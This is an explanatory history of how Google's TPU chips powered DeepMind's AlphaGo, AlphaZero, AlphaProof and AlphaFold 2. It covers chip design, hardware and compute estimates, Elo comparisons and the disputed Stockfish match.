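# Google's TPUs in DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold

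## The first TPU and AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, 2013–2016

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google began using the first ones in its data centres in 2015. In 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for about £400 million, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. DeepMind later used TPUs in three of its best-known systems. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind used the chips differently in each system, and in AlphaGo's it used them to run the trained networks during the match.

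A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training means adjusting the weights from examples. Inference means running the network with the weights fixed, for instance to evaluate a board position. In the mid-2010s researchers commonly did both on GPUs, which are graphics chips that also suit this arithmetic. The GPUs they used were usually from Nvidia. Google built its first TPU only for inference.

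### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go is played on a board of 19 by 19 points. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every line to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network. The policy network, first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, gives each legal move a probability. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

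AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which built a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation started from the position on the board and moved down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q was the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u was a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P was the policy network's probability for the move and N was the number of visits so far. The search therefore tried probable moves early, and a move's bonus shrank as its visits increased. At the end of the path, AlphaGo scored the new position once with the value network and once by playing the game out with a crude but very fast method of choosing moves, then averaged the two scores. It then updated Q and N along the path. When its search time ended, it played the move with the most visits.

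The networks accounted for almost all the computation. The crude move-picker took 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds, 1,500 times as long. AlphaGo queued positions for the GPUs and kept adjusting how many visits a position needed before joining the tree, so that positions entered the queue no faster than the GPUs could evaluate them. Faster chips would let the networks evaluate more positions in the same thinking time.

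Silver and colleagues (2016) showed how much speed mattered when they varied the policy network's width, the number of feature maps, or planes, that each layer computes across the board. Their standard network had 192 planes. A version with 256 won 67% of games against it when both sides moved straight from the network, without search. Inside the full search, the wider network won only 55%, because each evaluation took 7.1 milliseconds instead of 4.8. They also tried averaging the wider network's outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. This version won 69% of games without search but only 5% with it, because each position took 55.3 milliseconds to evaluate.

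### A chip for inference

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, traces the TPU project to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing demand on Google's data centres. Slides for an August 2017 conference, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, put the need at two to three times Google's whole fleet if it used only CPUs. Google aimed to beat GPUs tenfold on cost-performance for inference. For training it bought GPUs, 40,000 of them in 2014 for around $130 million, according to The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*.

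Google deployed the TPU 15 months after starting the project. It helped that the chip used an old, well-understood manufacturing process, ran at a modest 700 MHz, and was designed only for inference. Eight-bit integers are usually precise enough for inference, and multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running sum. With each of the 65,536 units performing these two operations 700 million times a second, the chip's peak speed is 92 trillion operations per second.

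Engineers call this design a systolic array. The weights stay in place in the grid while the inputs move through it from the left, one cell per tick. Passing numbers between neighbouring cells saves energy, because reading from a large memory uses far more energy than the arithmetic does. The chip's weak point was that it loaded weights slowly, at only 34 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for a die (a single piece of silicon) of Nvidia's K80 GPU. To run at full speed, it had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times after loading it.

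A Go network was one of the few Google networks that could do that. AlphaGo used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every point of the board, so the chip can use each weight many times per load. Jouppi and colleagues measured six programs under code names, including two convolutional networks, CNN0 and CNN1. They state that one of these is AlphaGo and the other is Inception, an image-recognition network, but they don't say which is which.

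CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo, though this is an inference. It consists of only convolutional layers, 16 of them, much like AlphaGo's policy network, whereas CNN1 has 89 layers of several types. The stronger evidence is that CNN0 performed 2,888 operations per byte of weights on batches of 8 inputs, and 2,888 is exactly 8 times the 361 points on a Go board. CNN0 may not be the version that played Lee Sedol, which used networks with 12 convolutional layers.

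CNN0 ran at 86 trillion operations per second on the new chip, while none of the other five programs exceeded 14.1 trillion. Per die, the TPU ran CNN0 40.3 times as fast as an Intel Haswell CPU and 25.4 times as fast as the K80. The CPU comparison somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage because the CPU was using floating point. In the one program for which the engineers had written 8-bit CPU code, that code ran about 3.5 times faster. The 86 trillion figure may also be a little high. Counters on the chip showed that the grid was busy 78% of the time, which would give about 72 trillion, and Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that their two kinds of measurement do not agree perfectly.

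On the cycles when the grid was busy, CNN0 used all of its units and CNN1 used about half. A layer that takes in 256 planes and puts out 256 fills a 256-by-256 grid exactly, and DeepMind chose that width for the networks that played Lee. The older width of 192 would have filled 192 × 192 units, or 56% of the grid. DeepMind may not have widened the networks to suit the chip, since it had already tried 256 planes on GPUs and 256 is a common width.

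### From 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs

DeepMind later named its versions after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Fan played on 176 GPUs and AlphaGo Lee on 48 TPUs, in each case spread over many machines. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Fan's networks on 50 GPUs, spending about three weeks on human games, a day on self-play to improve the policy network, and a week on the value network.

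By a rough estimate from Google's benchmark, AlphaGo Lee could evaluate four to five times as many positions per second as AlphaGo Fan. If a TPU did the work of 25.4 K80 dies, AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs did the work of about 1,200, or seven times AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs. But AlphaGo Lee's networks were wider, and judging by the GPU timings of 7.1 and 4.8 milliseconds, each evaluation took about one and a half times as much computation as before. The estimate assumes that AlphaGo Fan ran on K80s and that both systems kept their chips as busy as the benchmark did.

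The power figures support the first assumption. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, published a chart of the versions' thermal design power, the heat that a machine's cooling must be able to carry away. AlphaGo Fan stands at a little over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee at about 10,000. The server specifications that Jouppi and colleagues give for the K80 and the TPU lead to the same totals:

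| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 176 GPU dies | 48 TPUs |
| Chips per server | 8 | 4 |
| Servers | 22 | 12 |
| Design power per server | 1,838 W | 861 W |
| Total design power | 40.4 kW | 10.3 kW |
| Typical draw of a busy server | 991 W | 384 W |
| Total at that draw | 21.8 kW | 4.6 kW |

Other ways of counting do not match the chart. The chips alone would come to 26.4 kilowatts for AlphaGo Fan and 3.6 for AlphaGo Lee. If "176 GPUs" meant 176 K80 cards, with two dies on each, AlphaGo Fan would need 44 servers and 81 kilowatts. DeepMind therefore very probably counted each die as a GPU and added up the power of whole servers. Design power is a maximum, and the last two rows of the table show that servers of these types drew roughly half as much in Google's data centres even when busy. On either measure, AlphaGo Lee needed about a quarter of AlphaGo Fan's power or less.

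### The hardware reports of 2016

None of this was public during the match. After the first game, Business Insider reported that AlphaGo was running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, citing DeepMind's paper of January 2016. In the paper, those numbers describe the system that had beaten Fan Hui. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) gave 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs for the version playing Lee. The January paper lists that set-up too, as the largest in a test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware. It was 28 rating points stronger than the 176-GPU system, but DeepMind never named it as the machine for either match.

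Google first disclosed the TPU on 18 May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that TPUs had powered AlphaGo in the match, and included a photograph of the server racks. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016) noted that Google had never before shared anything about the hardware behind its AI. Jouppi did not say how many chips AlphaGo used. The number, 48, was published in October 2017 in the paper on AlphaGo Zero, a later version that played on a single machine with four TPUs. That paper has led to a newer mistake in The Chip Letter, an otherwise careful history of the chip, which says that AlphaGo Zero beat Lee Sedol using four TPUs. DeepMind did not present AlphaGo Zero until a year and a half after the match.

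### Whether TPUs made AlphaGo look further ahead

In the same post, Jouppi wrote that TPUs had enabled AlphaGo "to 'think' much faster and look farther ahead between moves". The claim about speed is well supported, since Jouppi's own team measured it and Silver and colleagues (2017) also write that TPUs let AlphaGo Lee evaluate its networks faster during search. It is harder to say how much the speed improved AlphaGo's play.

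Playing strength in these papers is given as an Elo rating. Only differences between ratings matter, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. In DeepMind's internal tournament, at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739, a 595-point gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in May 2017 that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a head start of three stones, according to Andy Okun, who heard him at a Go summit in Wuzhen, China.

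But DeepMind had also changed the networks, making them larger and training them for more iterations. The value network learned from better games too. AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games in which the policy network played itself without any search. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind used fast games played by the whole program, including search, and repeated the cycle of play and training several times. DeepMind has not published a test of the same networks on both sets of chips, which would separate the effect of the hardware from that of the other changes.

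The closest comparison is a scaling test from January 2016, in which Silver and colleagues (2016) varied the hardware but kept the networks the same, at two seconds a move. On one machine, a second GPU added 557 Elo points, while going from four GPUs to eight added 40. Across many machines, going from 64 GPUs to 176 added 203 points, and going from 176 to 280 added only 28. More hardware was therefore already adding little to AlphaGo Fan's strength, and running four or five times faster would hardly have added the 595 points that separated it from AlphaGo Lee.

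The curve may understate what TPUs could do, though. Adding GPUs lets a program run more simulations in parallel, but many of them must start before the others have returned results. A faster chip returns each result sooner, so the next simulation starts with more information. Speed also changed which networks were worth using. On GPUs, the wider network with 256 planes lost most of its advantage during search because it was slow. DeepMind could keep more of that advantage on a chip that ran the network many times faster, so part of the gain from larger networks may also be due to the hardware.

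In IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver and his colleague Ioannis Antonoglou recall the months before the match, when Antonoglou helped get the models running efficiently on GPUs and then on "brand-new TPUs". AlphaGo Fan still ran on GPUs in October 2015, so the match version most likely moved to TPUs in the five months after that.

The strongest claims for the chip come from Jonathan Ross, who worked on the first TPU and then left to found Groq. Groq makes inference chips, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that faster inference makes for better AI. In a talk from about 2024, *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, he said that moving AlphaGo to the TPU was the last thing he worked on at Google, and that 48 TPUs then beat 170 GPUs in 99 games out of 100 "with the exact same software". A score of 99% implies a lead of about 800 Elo points. That is more than the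 published gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, even though that gap also reflects better networks.

Ross's later figures vary. He gave an interview in July 2026, after moving to Nvidia, and its published summary, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026), puts AlphaGo's rating at 3,200 on GPUs and 3,900 on his chip. Those numbers are close to DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, so he may have been remembering a comparison between two versions with different networks. Podcast Alpha's summary of the same interview, *Jonathan Ross on Groq* (2026), puts the gain for an identical model at 300 points or more. A gain of about 300 would be half of the published 595, and the larger networks and better training would account for the rest. Of the figures attributed to Ross, this is the easiest to reconcile with DeepMind's, but it comes from one listener's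 summary of what Ross remembered ten years later.

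## Self-play on thousands of TPUs in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from 2017

In January 2017, ten months after the match with Lee Sedol, a much stronger version called AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, compared with 48 TPUs for the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented that October, also played on four TPUs, but it had learned Go without training on human games. It produced its own training data by playing against itself, which required far more hardware than any match.

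### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero merges AlphaGo's policy and value networks into a single network that outputs move probabilities, p, and a predicted winner, v. The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are useless. To choose each move in a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, without the fast playouts of earlier versions. It then converts the number of visits to each move into a second set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they take into account what could follow each move. The program picks its move from π. When the game ends, it labels every position with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.

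Training makes the network imitate its own search. The program draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network mispredicts the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. After enough training, the network immediately proposes moves that it previously needed 1,600 simulations to find. A search that starts from these proposals finds even better moves, which become the next training targets. As a safeguard, Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. It took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them.

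Nearly all the computing in this loop is inference. In a three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on about 1.4 billion positions, in 700,000 steps of 2,048 positions each. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how to change each weight. But if a game lasted 211 moves, self-play required up to 1.7 trillion evaluations, and so nearly 400 times as much arithmetic as training.

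Google's first TPU suited self-play. AlphaGo Zero's search sent positions to the network in batches of eight, and CNN0 had run well at that batch size in Google's benchmark. The practice games were also independent of one another, so DeepMind could play as many at once as its chips allowed.

### What AlphaGo Zero ran on

DeepMind trained two AlphaGo Zero networks, though accounts of the program often treat them as one. The smaller network trained for three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time controls of the Seoul match. The larger one, with twice as many layers, trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, and beat Master 89–11.

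AlphaGo Master was rated more than 1,100 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs, so extra playing hardware can't explain the improvement. Silver and colleagues traced much of it to the design of the network. They trained four designs on the same self-play games and found that using a residual network, a newer type of convolutional network, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo's growing efficiency to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances".

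AlphaGo Zero played its match on four TPUs, but DeepMind trained its network with 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers. Silver and colleagues did not disclose the hardware used for the practice games. Confusing the match hardware with the training hardware is a common mistake. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won "using less computing power and only three days of training time", which is right about the match but leaves out the hardware used for training.

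A single machine could not have done it. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, points out that at the published 0.4 seconds per move, one machine would make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. That is only about 3,000 games. Assuming an average of 211 moves per game, the post estimates how many machines DeepMind needed:

4,900,000 games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

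With four TPUs in each machine, the total is 6,380 TPUs. In his lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimated a lower number of games in parallel, about 1,000. He put the total thinking time at about eight years, which works out to 129 moves per game. Games may well have been shorter than 211 moves, since the program resigned most games it was clearly losing. The assumption that each practice game had four TPUs to itself, as in a match, is more doubtful, because DeepMind's later figures for AlphaZero suggest that each had only one.

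### AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs

AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, preprint, December 2017) disclosed the self-play hardware this time. Self-play ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs. The networks were trained on 64 second-generation TPUs, which Google had built for training as well as inference, instead of the GPUs used for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind also simplified the loop by cutting the search to 800 simulations per move and dropping the test matches between networks, so that self-play always used the latest weights.

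A year later, *Science* published the final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. The training figures for chess and shogi stayed the same, but those for Go changed. The first three rows of the table below give DeepMind's figures. The last two rows follow from them if all 5,000 TPUs were busy throughout and each ran one search at a time.

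| | Chess | Shogi | Go (2017 preprint) | Go (2018 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million | 140 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| TPU-hours of self-play | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 | 201 |

For chess, 5,000 TPUs working for 9 hours at 40 milliseconds a move would make about 4 billion moves. Divided among 44 million games, that is 92 moves per game, or 46 by each player, which is a plausible length. The same calculation gives plausible lengths for shogi and Go.

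The search speeds are better evidence that each practice game used one TPU. In chess practice games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 per second. In matches on four TPUs, it searched 80,000 positions per second, four times as many. The ratio is the same in shogi (10,000 and 40,000) and Go (4,000 and 16,000). DeepMind's published settings, which its researcher Matthew Lai posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), also specify 5,000 "actors" (the processes that play the games), which is one for each TPU.

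The moves-per-game figures rely on speeds that may not hold over a whole game. In the same thread, Lai wrote that he believed the preprint's speeds came from the opening position, and that the average over whole chess games was 60,000 positions per second. If self-play was slower by the same proportion, a chess game would average about 69 moves, which is short but possible.

AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds also equal 4,000 per second, the speed of AlphaZero's Go network on one TPU. The two programs use the same network architecture. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run therefore probably needed between 1,000 and 1,600 TPUs, depending on the length of the games, rather than 6,380. The 40-day run would have needed about 1,400 if games lasted 211 moves and the larger network took twice as long per move. DeepMind could therefore have used much the same set of chips for both runs.

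AlphaZero became best known for overtaking Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Self-play during those four hours used 20,000 TPU-hours. A single machine with four TPUs, like the one AlphaZero used in matches, would have needed about seven months to play the same games. AlphaZero had trained on more than a billion positions by the time it overtook Stockfish, so the short training time depended as much on how many games DeepMind could play in parallel as on how quickly the method learns.

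The preprint gives the number of second-generation TPUs used for training as 64, but the *Science* paper gives it as 16 and doesn't explain the change. Google mounted these chips four to a board, so DeepMind may have counted chips in the preprint and boards in the final paper. The training times for chess and shogi are the same in both versions, which would fit that explanation.

For Go, DeepMind evidently reported a different run in 2018. In a mailing-list post, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) asked whether the new figures were a typing error. That is unlikely, because the new time and number of games still give a reasonable game length, and other results changed too. AlphaZero now took 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee instead of 8, although it needed fewer than half as many training steps. It played about 200 games per step, up from 30.

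The longer run used nine times as many TPU-hours, but AlphaZero's score against the three-day AlphaGo Zero rose only from 60% in a 100-game match to 61%. The two matches had different time limits, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The preprint's headline claim was that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, but in the final paper's longer run it took more than 24 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee.

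### The dispute over the Stockfish match

In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs. Stockfish had 64 CPU threads and a one-gigabyte hash table, the memory in which a chess program stores positions it has already evaluated. Many in computer chess thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post, lists the main objections: the hash table was too small for so many threads, Stockfish played without its usual opening book and endgame tables, and it had to spend exactly one minute on every move, whether obvious or critical.

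Others objected to the TPUs themselves. In *Historic Milestone*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one poster argued that AlphaZero had a "huge unfair advantage" because nobody could buy the chips it ran on. Another estimated that the four TPUs were equivalent to about 2,000 CPU cores. In another thread, *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware*, a third poster estimated only 60 cores, roughly a match for Stockfish's 64 threads. Both estimates rest on Google's finding that a TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU. The lower estimate treats each CPU as a single thread, but Google had compared the TPU with an 18-core chip, so the benchmark better supports the estimate of 2,000.

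The difference in hardware is still a poor measure of fairness, because Stockfish at that time did not use a neural network and could gain nothing from a TPU. Muller (2017) made this point in *Alpha Zero plays chess*, and wrote that a TPU was no more powerful than a top CPU by number of transistors or power consumption, but that the two were good at different work. AlphaZero would have been orders of magnitude slower on an ordinary CPU.

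The preprint didn't mention AlphaZero's CPU. A poster in the TalkChess thread suspected that the machine had a powerful one, probably the same one that Stockfish ran on, but Muller dismissed this as "pure guessing". The *Science* paper confirms that AlphaZero used 44 CPU cores in addition to its four TPUs.

For that paper, DeepMind played a new match of 1,000 games under conditions close to those of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which Stockfish had won in 2016. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide among its moves as it chose. Stockfish also had a larger hash table, of 32 gigabytes, and endgame tables, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score fell from 64% in the original match to 57%, which corresponds to a drop in its lead from about 100 Elo points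 to about 50. The original conditions therefore probably favored AlphaZero, though longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the championship's opening positions.

In the test most relevant to the hardware complaint, AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. It still won with a tenth of the time, when it searched only about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. A tenth of the time on four TPUs is much like the full time on less than half of one TPU, so AlphaZero didn't need all four to win, though it did need a chip that ran the network fast. Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time, as chess24 noted, and if Muller was right, using only a CPU would have slowed AlphaZero more than 30-fold.

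Silver and colleagues also answered the complaint that nobody could buy a TPU, writing that a first-generation TPU is roughly as fast at inference as Nvidia's Titan V, although the two designs are not directly comparable. A 2018 blog post by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, called the Titan V "commodity hardware". ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* added that the Titan V performed almost identically to a new $1,200 graphics card. By late 2018, a chess enthusiast could have bought hardware comparable to AlphaZero's match machine, but generating training games at AlphaZero's rate would have taken about 5,000 such cards.

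One poster in the thread *Alphazero news* calculated from DeepMind's results that AlphaZero had a lead of 32 Elo points, and thought the latest Stockfish might already have closed it if each program had about $20,000 of hardware. Outsiders could not run AlphaZero to check. Lai wrote in the thread that the program was "tightly-coupled" with DeepMind's and Google's systems, so releasing it would be a lot of work for little scientific value. DeepMind published detailed pseudocode instead.

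### AlphaProof, from 2024

DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to mathematics in AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 after the system had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and the combined score was equal to a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the computing figures in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

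AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It treats the current state of a proof like a board position and the next proof step like a move. A network with 3 billion weights proposes steps and estimates how many remain, a tree search explores those steps, and the network learns from successful attempts. Because mathematical problems don't all start from the same position, as chess games do, DeepMind needed a huge supply of them for practice. It used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Many formal versions did not match the originals, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

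This translation took about 100,000 TPU-days. The main self-training run took 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs working for 20 days. An intermediate stage, in which the network learned from human-written Lean proofs, took about 10 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues do not give a figure for the network's initial training on code and mathematical text.

AlphaProof's main run used about as many TPU-days as AlphaZero's longer Go run, which took about 65,000. But AlphaProof used the v6e, from Google's sixth generation of TPUs, and each v6e does far more arithmetic per second than the 2015 chip used for AlphaZero's self-play.

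AlphaProof also differs from AlphaZero in how much computing it can spend after training. AlphaZero played its matches on four TPUs with its weights fixed. For a hard problem, AlphaProof can generate hundreds of thousands of variants of it and train on them before trying the original again. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry:

| Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
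|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 58.3% |

The last row amounts to 12,000 TPU-hours per problem. AlphaZero used 20,000 TPU-hours of self-play, on much slower chips, before it overtook Stockfish. At the 2024 Olympiad, each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of this extra training. Hubert and colleagues write that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that a main aim of their future work is to develop more efficient algorithms.

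## The chips behind AlphaFold, from 2018

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just determined, and teams submit predictions before seeing the results. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites CASP's co-founder John Moult as saying that a score of about 90 is competitive with experiment.

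DeepMind first won CASP in 2018, with a version of AlphaFold that did not need TPUs. DeepMind trained the network on eight GPUs for about five days, according to its 2020 paper in *Nature*. For the 2020 contest, it designed a new network, AlphaFold 2, and trained it on TPUs. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

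### Training without self-play

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and a list of related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across the related sequences, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, refines it through 48 blocks of layers, and outputs the position of each atom. It learns by comparing its predicted atom positions with known structures.

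AlphaZero had needed 5,000 TPUs to produce its training games. Biologists had already produced AlphaFold 2's training examples over several decades and deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind could therefore use its TPUs for the training itself, which the first-generation chip was not built to do. DeepMind put the number of known structures at about 170,000, roughly the size of the whole archive in 2020. But the training set stopped at April 2018, and *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at about 132,000.

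One step did resemble self-play. DeepMind trained a preliminary network and used it to predict the unknown structures of 355,993 proteins. It then trained the final network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the more confident of these predictions and 25% from the archive. But the preliminary network generated this data only once, whereas AlphaZero kept playing new games throughout its training.

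### 64 chips for 11 days

Training AlphaFold 2 took 128 third-generation TPU cores, which are 64 chips. Press and industry accounts often double the number of chips. VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims its AI can predict how proteins will fold*, for example, reported the 128 cores as 128 TPUs. DeepMind's blog post refers to "16 TPUv3s", evidently counting boards of four chips, as DeepMind may also have done in its final AlphaZero paper. DeepMind's press release, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), gives only the number of cores.

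Jumper and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, which took about a week, the network learned from roughly 10 million random excerpts of proteins, each 256 amino acids long. The second stage lasted about four more days and used excerpts of 384. The total is

64 chips × 11 days × 24 hours ≈ 16,900 chip-hours

For comparison, AlphaZero's chess self-play took 45,000 TPU-hours. Google gives a third-generation chip's peak speed as 123 trillion operations per second, so 64 chips could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in 11 days, or 87 petaflop/s-days.

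The real figure was probably much lower. *FastFold* (2022) describes a faster version of the training program, which took 2.81 days on 256 and later 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the second stage, the 512 GPUs together performed 6.02 quadrillion operations per second. Even if they had kept up that rate for the full 2.81 days, the total would be 17 petaflop/s-days. If DeepMind's version needed about the same number of operations, its TPUs ran at no more than about a fifth of their peak speed.

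DeepMind could not have sped up AlphaFold 2's training simply by adding thousands of TPUs, as it could with AlphaZero's practice games, which ran independently. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples and combines their corrections before changing its weights. AlphaFold 2's batch held 128 proteins, one per core, so any extra cores would have had no protein to process. *ScaleFold* (2024) lists this limit among the main obstacles to faster training. Nvidia later got around it by doubling the batch and splitting each protein's calculation across eight GPUs. It then completed the first stage of training in 10 hours on 2,080 H100s.

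The 11 days cover one network. DeepMind announced that training took "a few weeks", which fits 11 days for the preliminary network and another 11 for the final one. AlphaFold 2 consists of five networks with different random starting points, and it uses the prediction with the highest confidence score. If DeepMind trained all five and the preliminary network in full, the six networks took about 101,000 chip-hours in total. The five may have shared some stages, which would make the total smaller.

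The preliminary network's predictions took additional computing. On one Nvidia V100 GPU, the released version of AlphaFold 2 needs 0.6 minutes for a protein of 256 amino acids and 1.1 minutes for one of 384. At those speeds, predicting 355,993 structures would take 3,600 to 6,500 GPU-hours, less than half the hours needed to train one network.

DeepMind has not published how much computing it used for the experiments that led to this design. It worked on AlphaFold for four years, so the experiments may well have used more computing than the final training. Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of the network with individual components removed, to measure how much each contributed. Such tests don't require full training runs. Ahdritz and colleagues found that their copy of AlphaFold 2 reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, so a team can compare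 many designs with the computing needed for one complete run. These short runs are less informative about the rarer local shapes in proteins, which the network has not yet learned at that stage.

### Predictions on GPUs

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on TPUs and used GPUs to make its contest predictions, the reverse of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained on GPUs and played on TPUs. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the 2020 CASP conference that each protein took 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days, according to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020). Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had developed a competing method, was not surprised by the amount of computing used for training. But he called the amount used for prediction "insane" and could not see what in the design required it.

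In the contest, AlphaFold 2 ran the main part of each network several times with different random selections of related sequences. Jumper and colleagues later found that skipping this repetition made prediction eight times faster with the same or very nearly the same accuracy. They also sped up the code with a better compiler. A protein of 2,500 amino acids still takes 2.1 hours per network and more memory than a single V100 has, because the table of amino acid pairs grows with the square of the protein's length.

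### RoseTTAFold and OpenFold

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose earlier method had come second in the 2020 contest, made the first serious attempt to match AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had not yet published its method, so Baker's group started from what DeepMind had said at the conference. The group presented the result, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), which appeared on the same day in July as DeepMind's paper.

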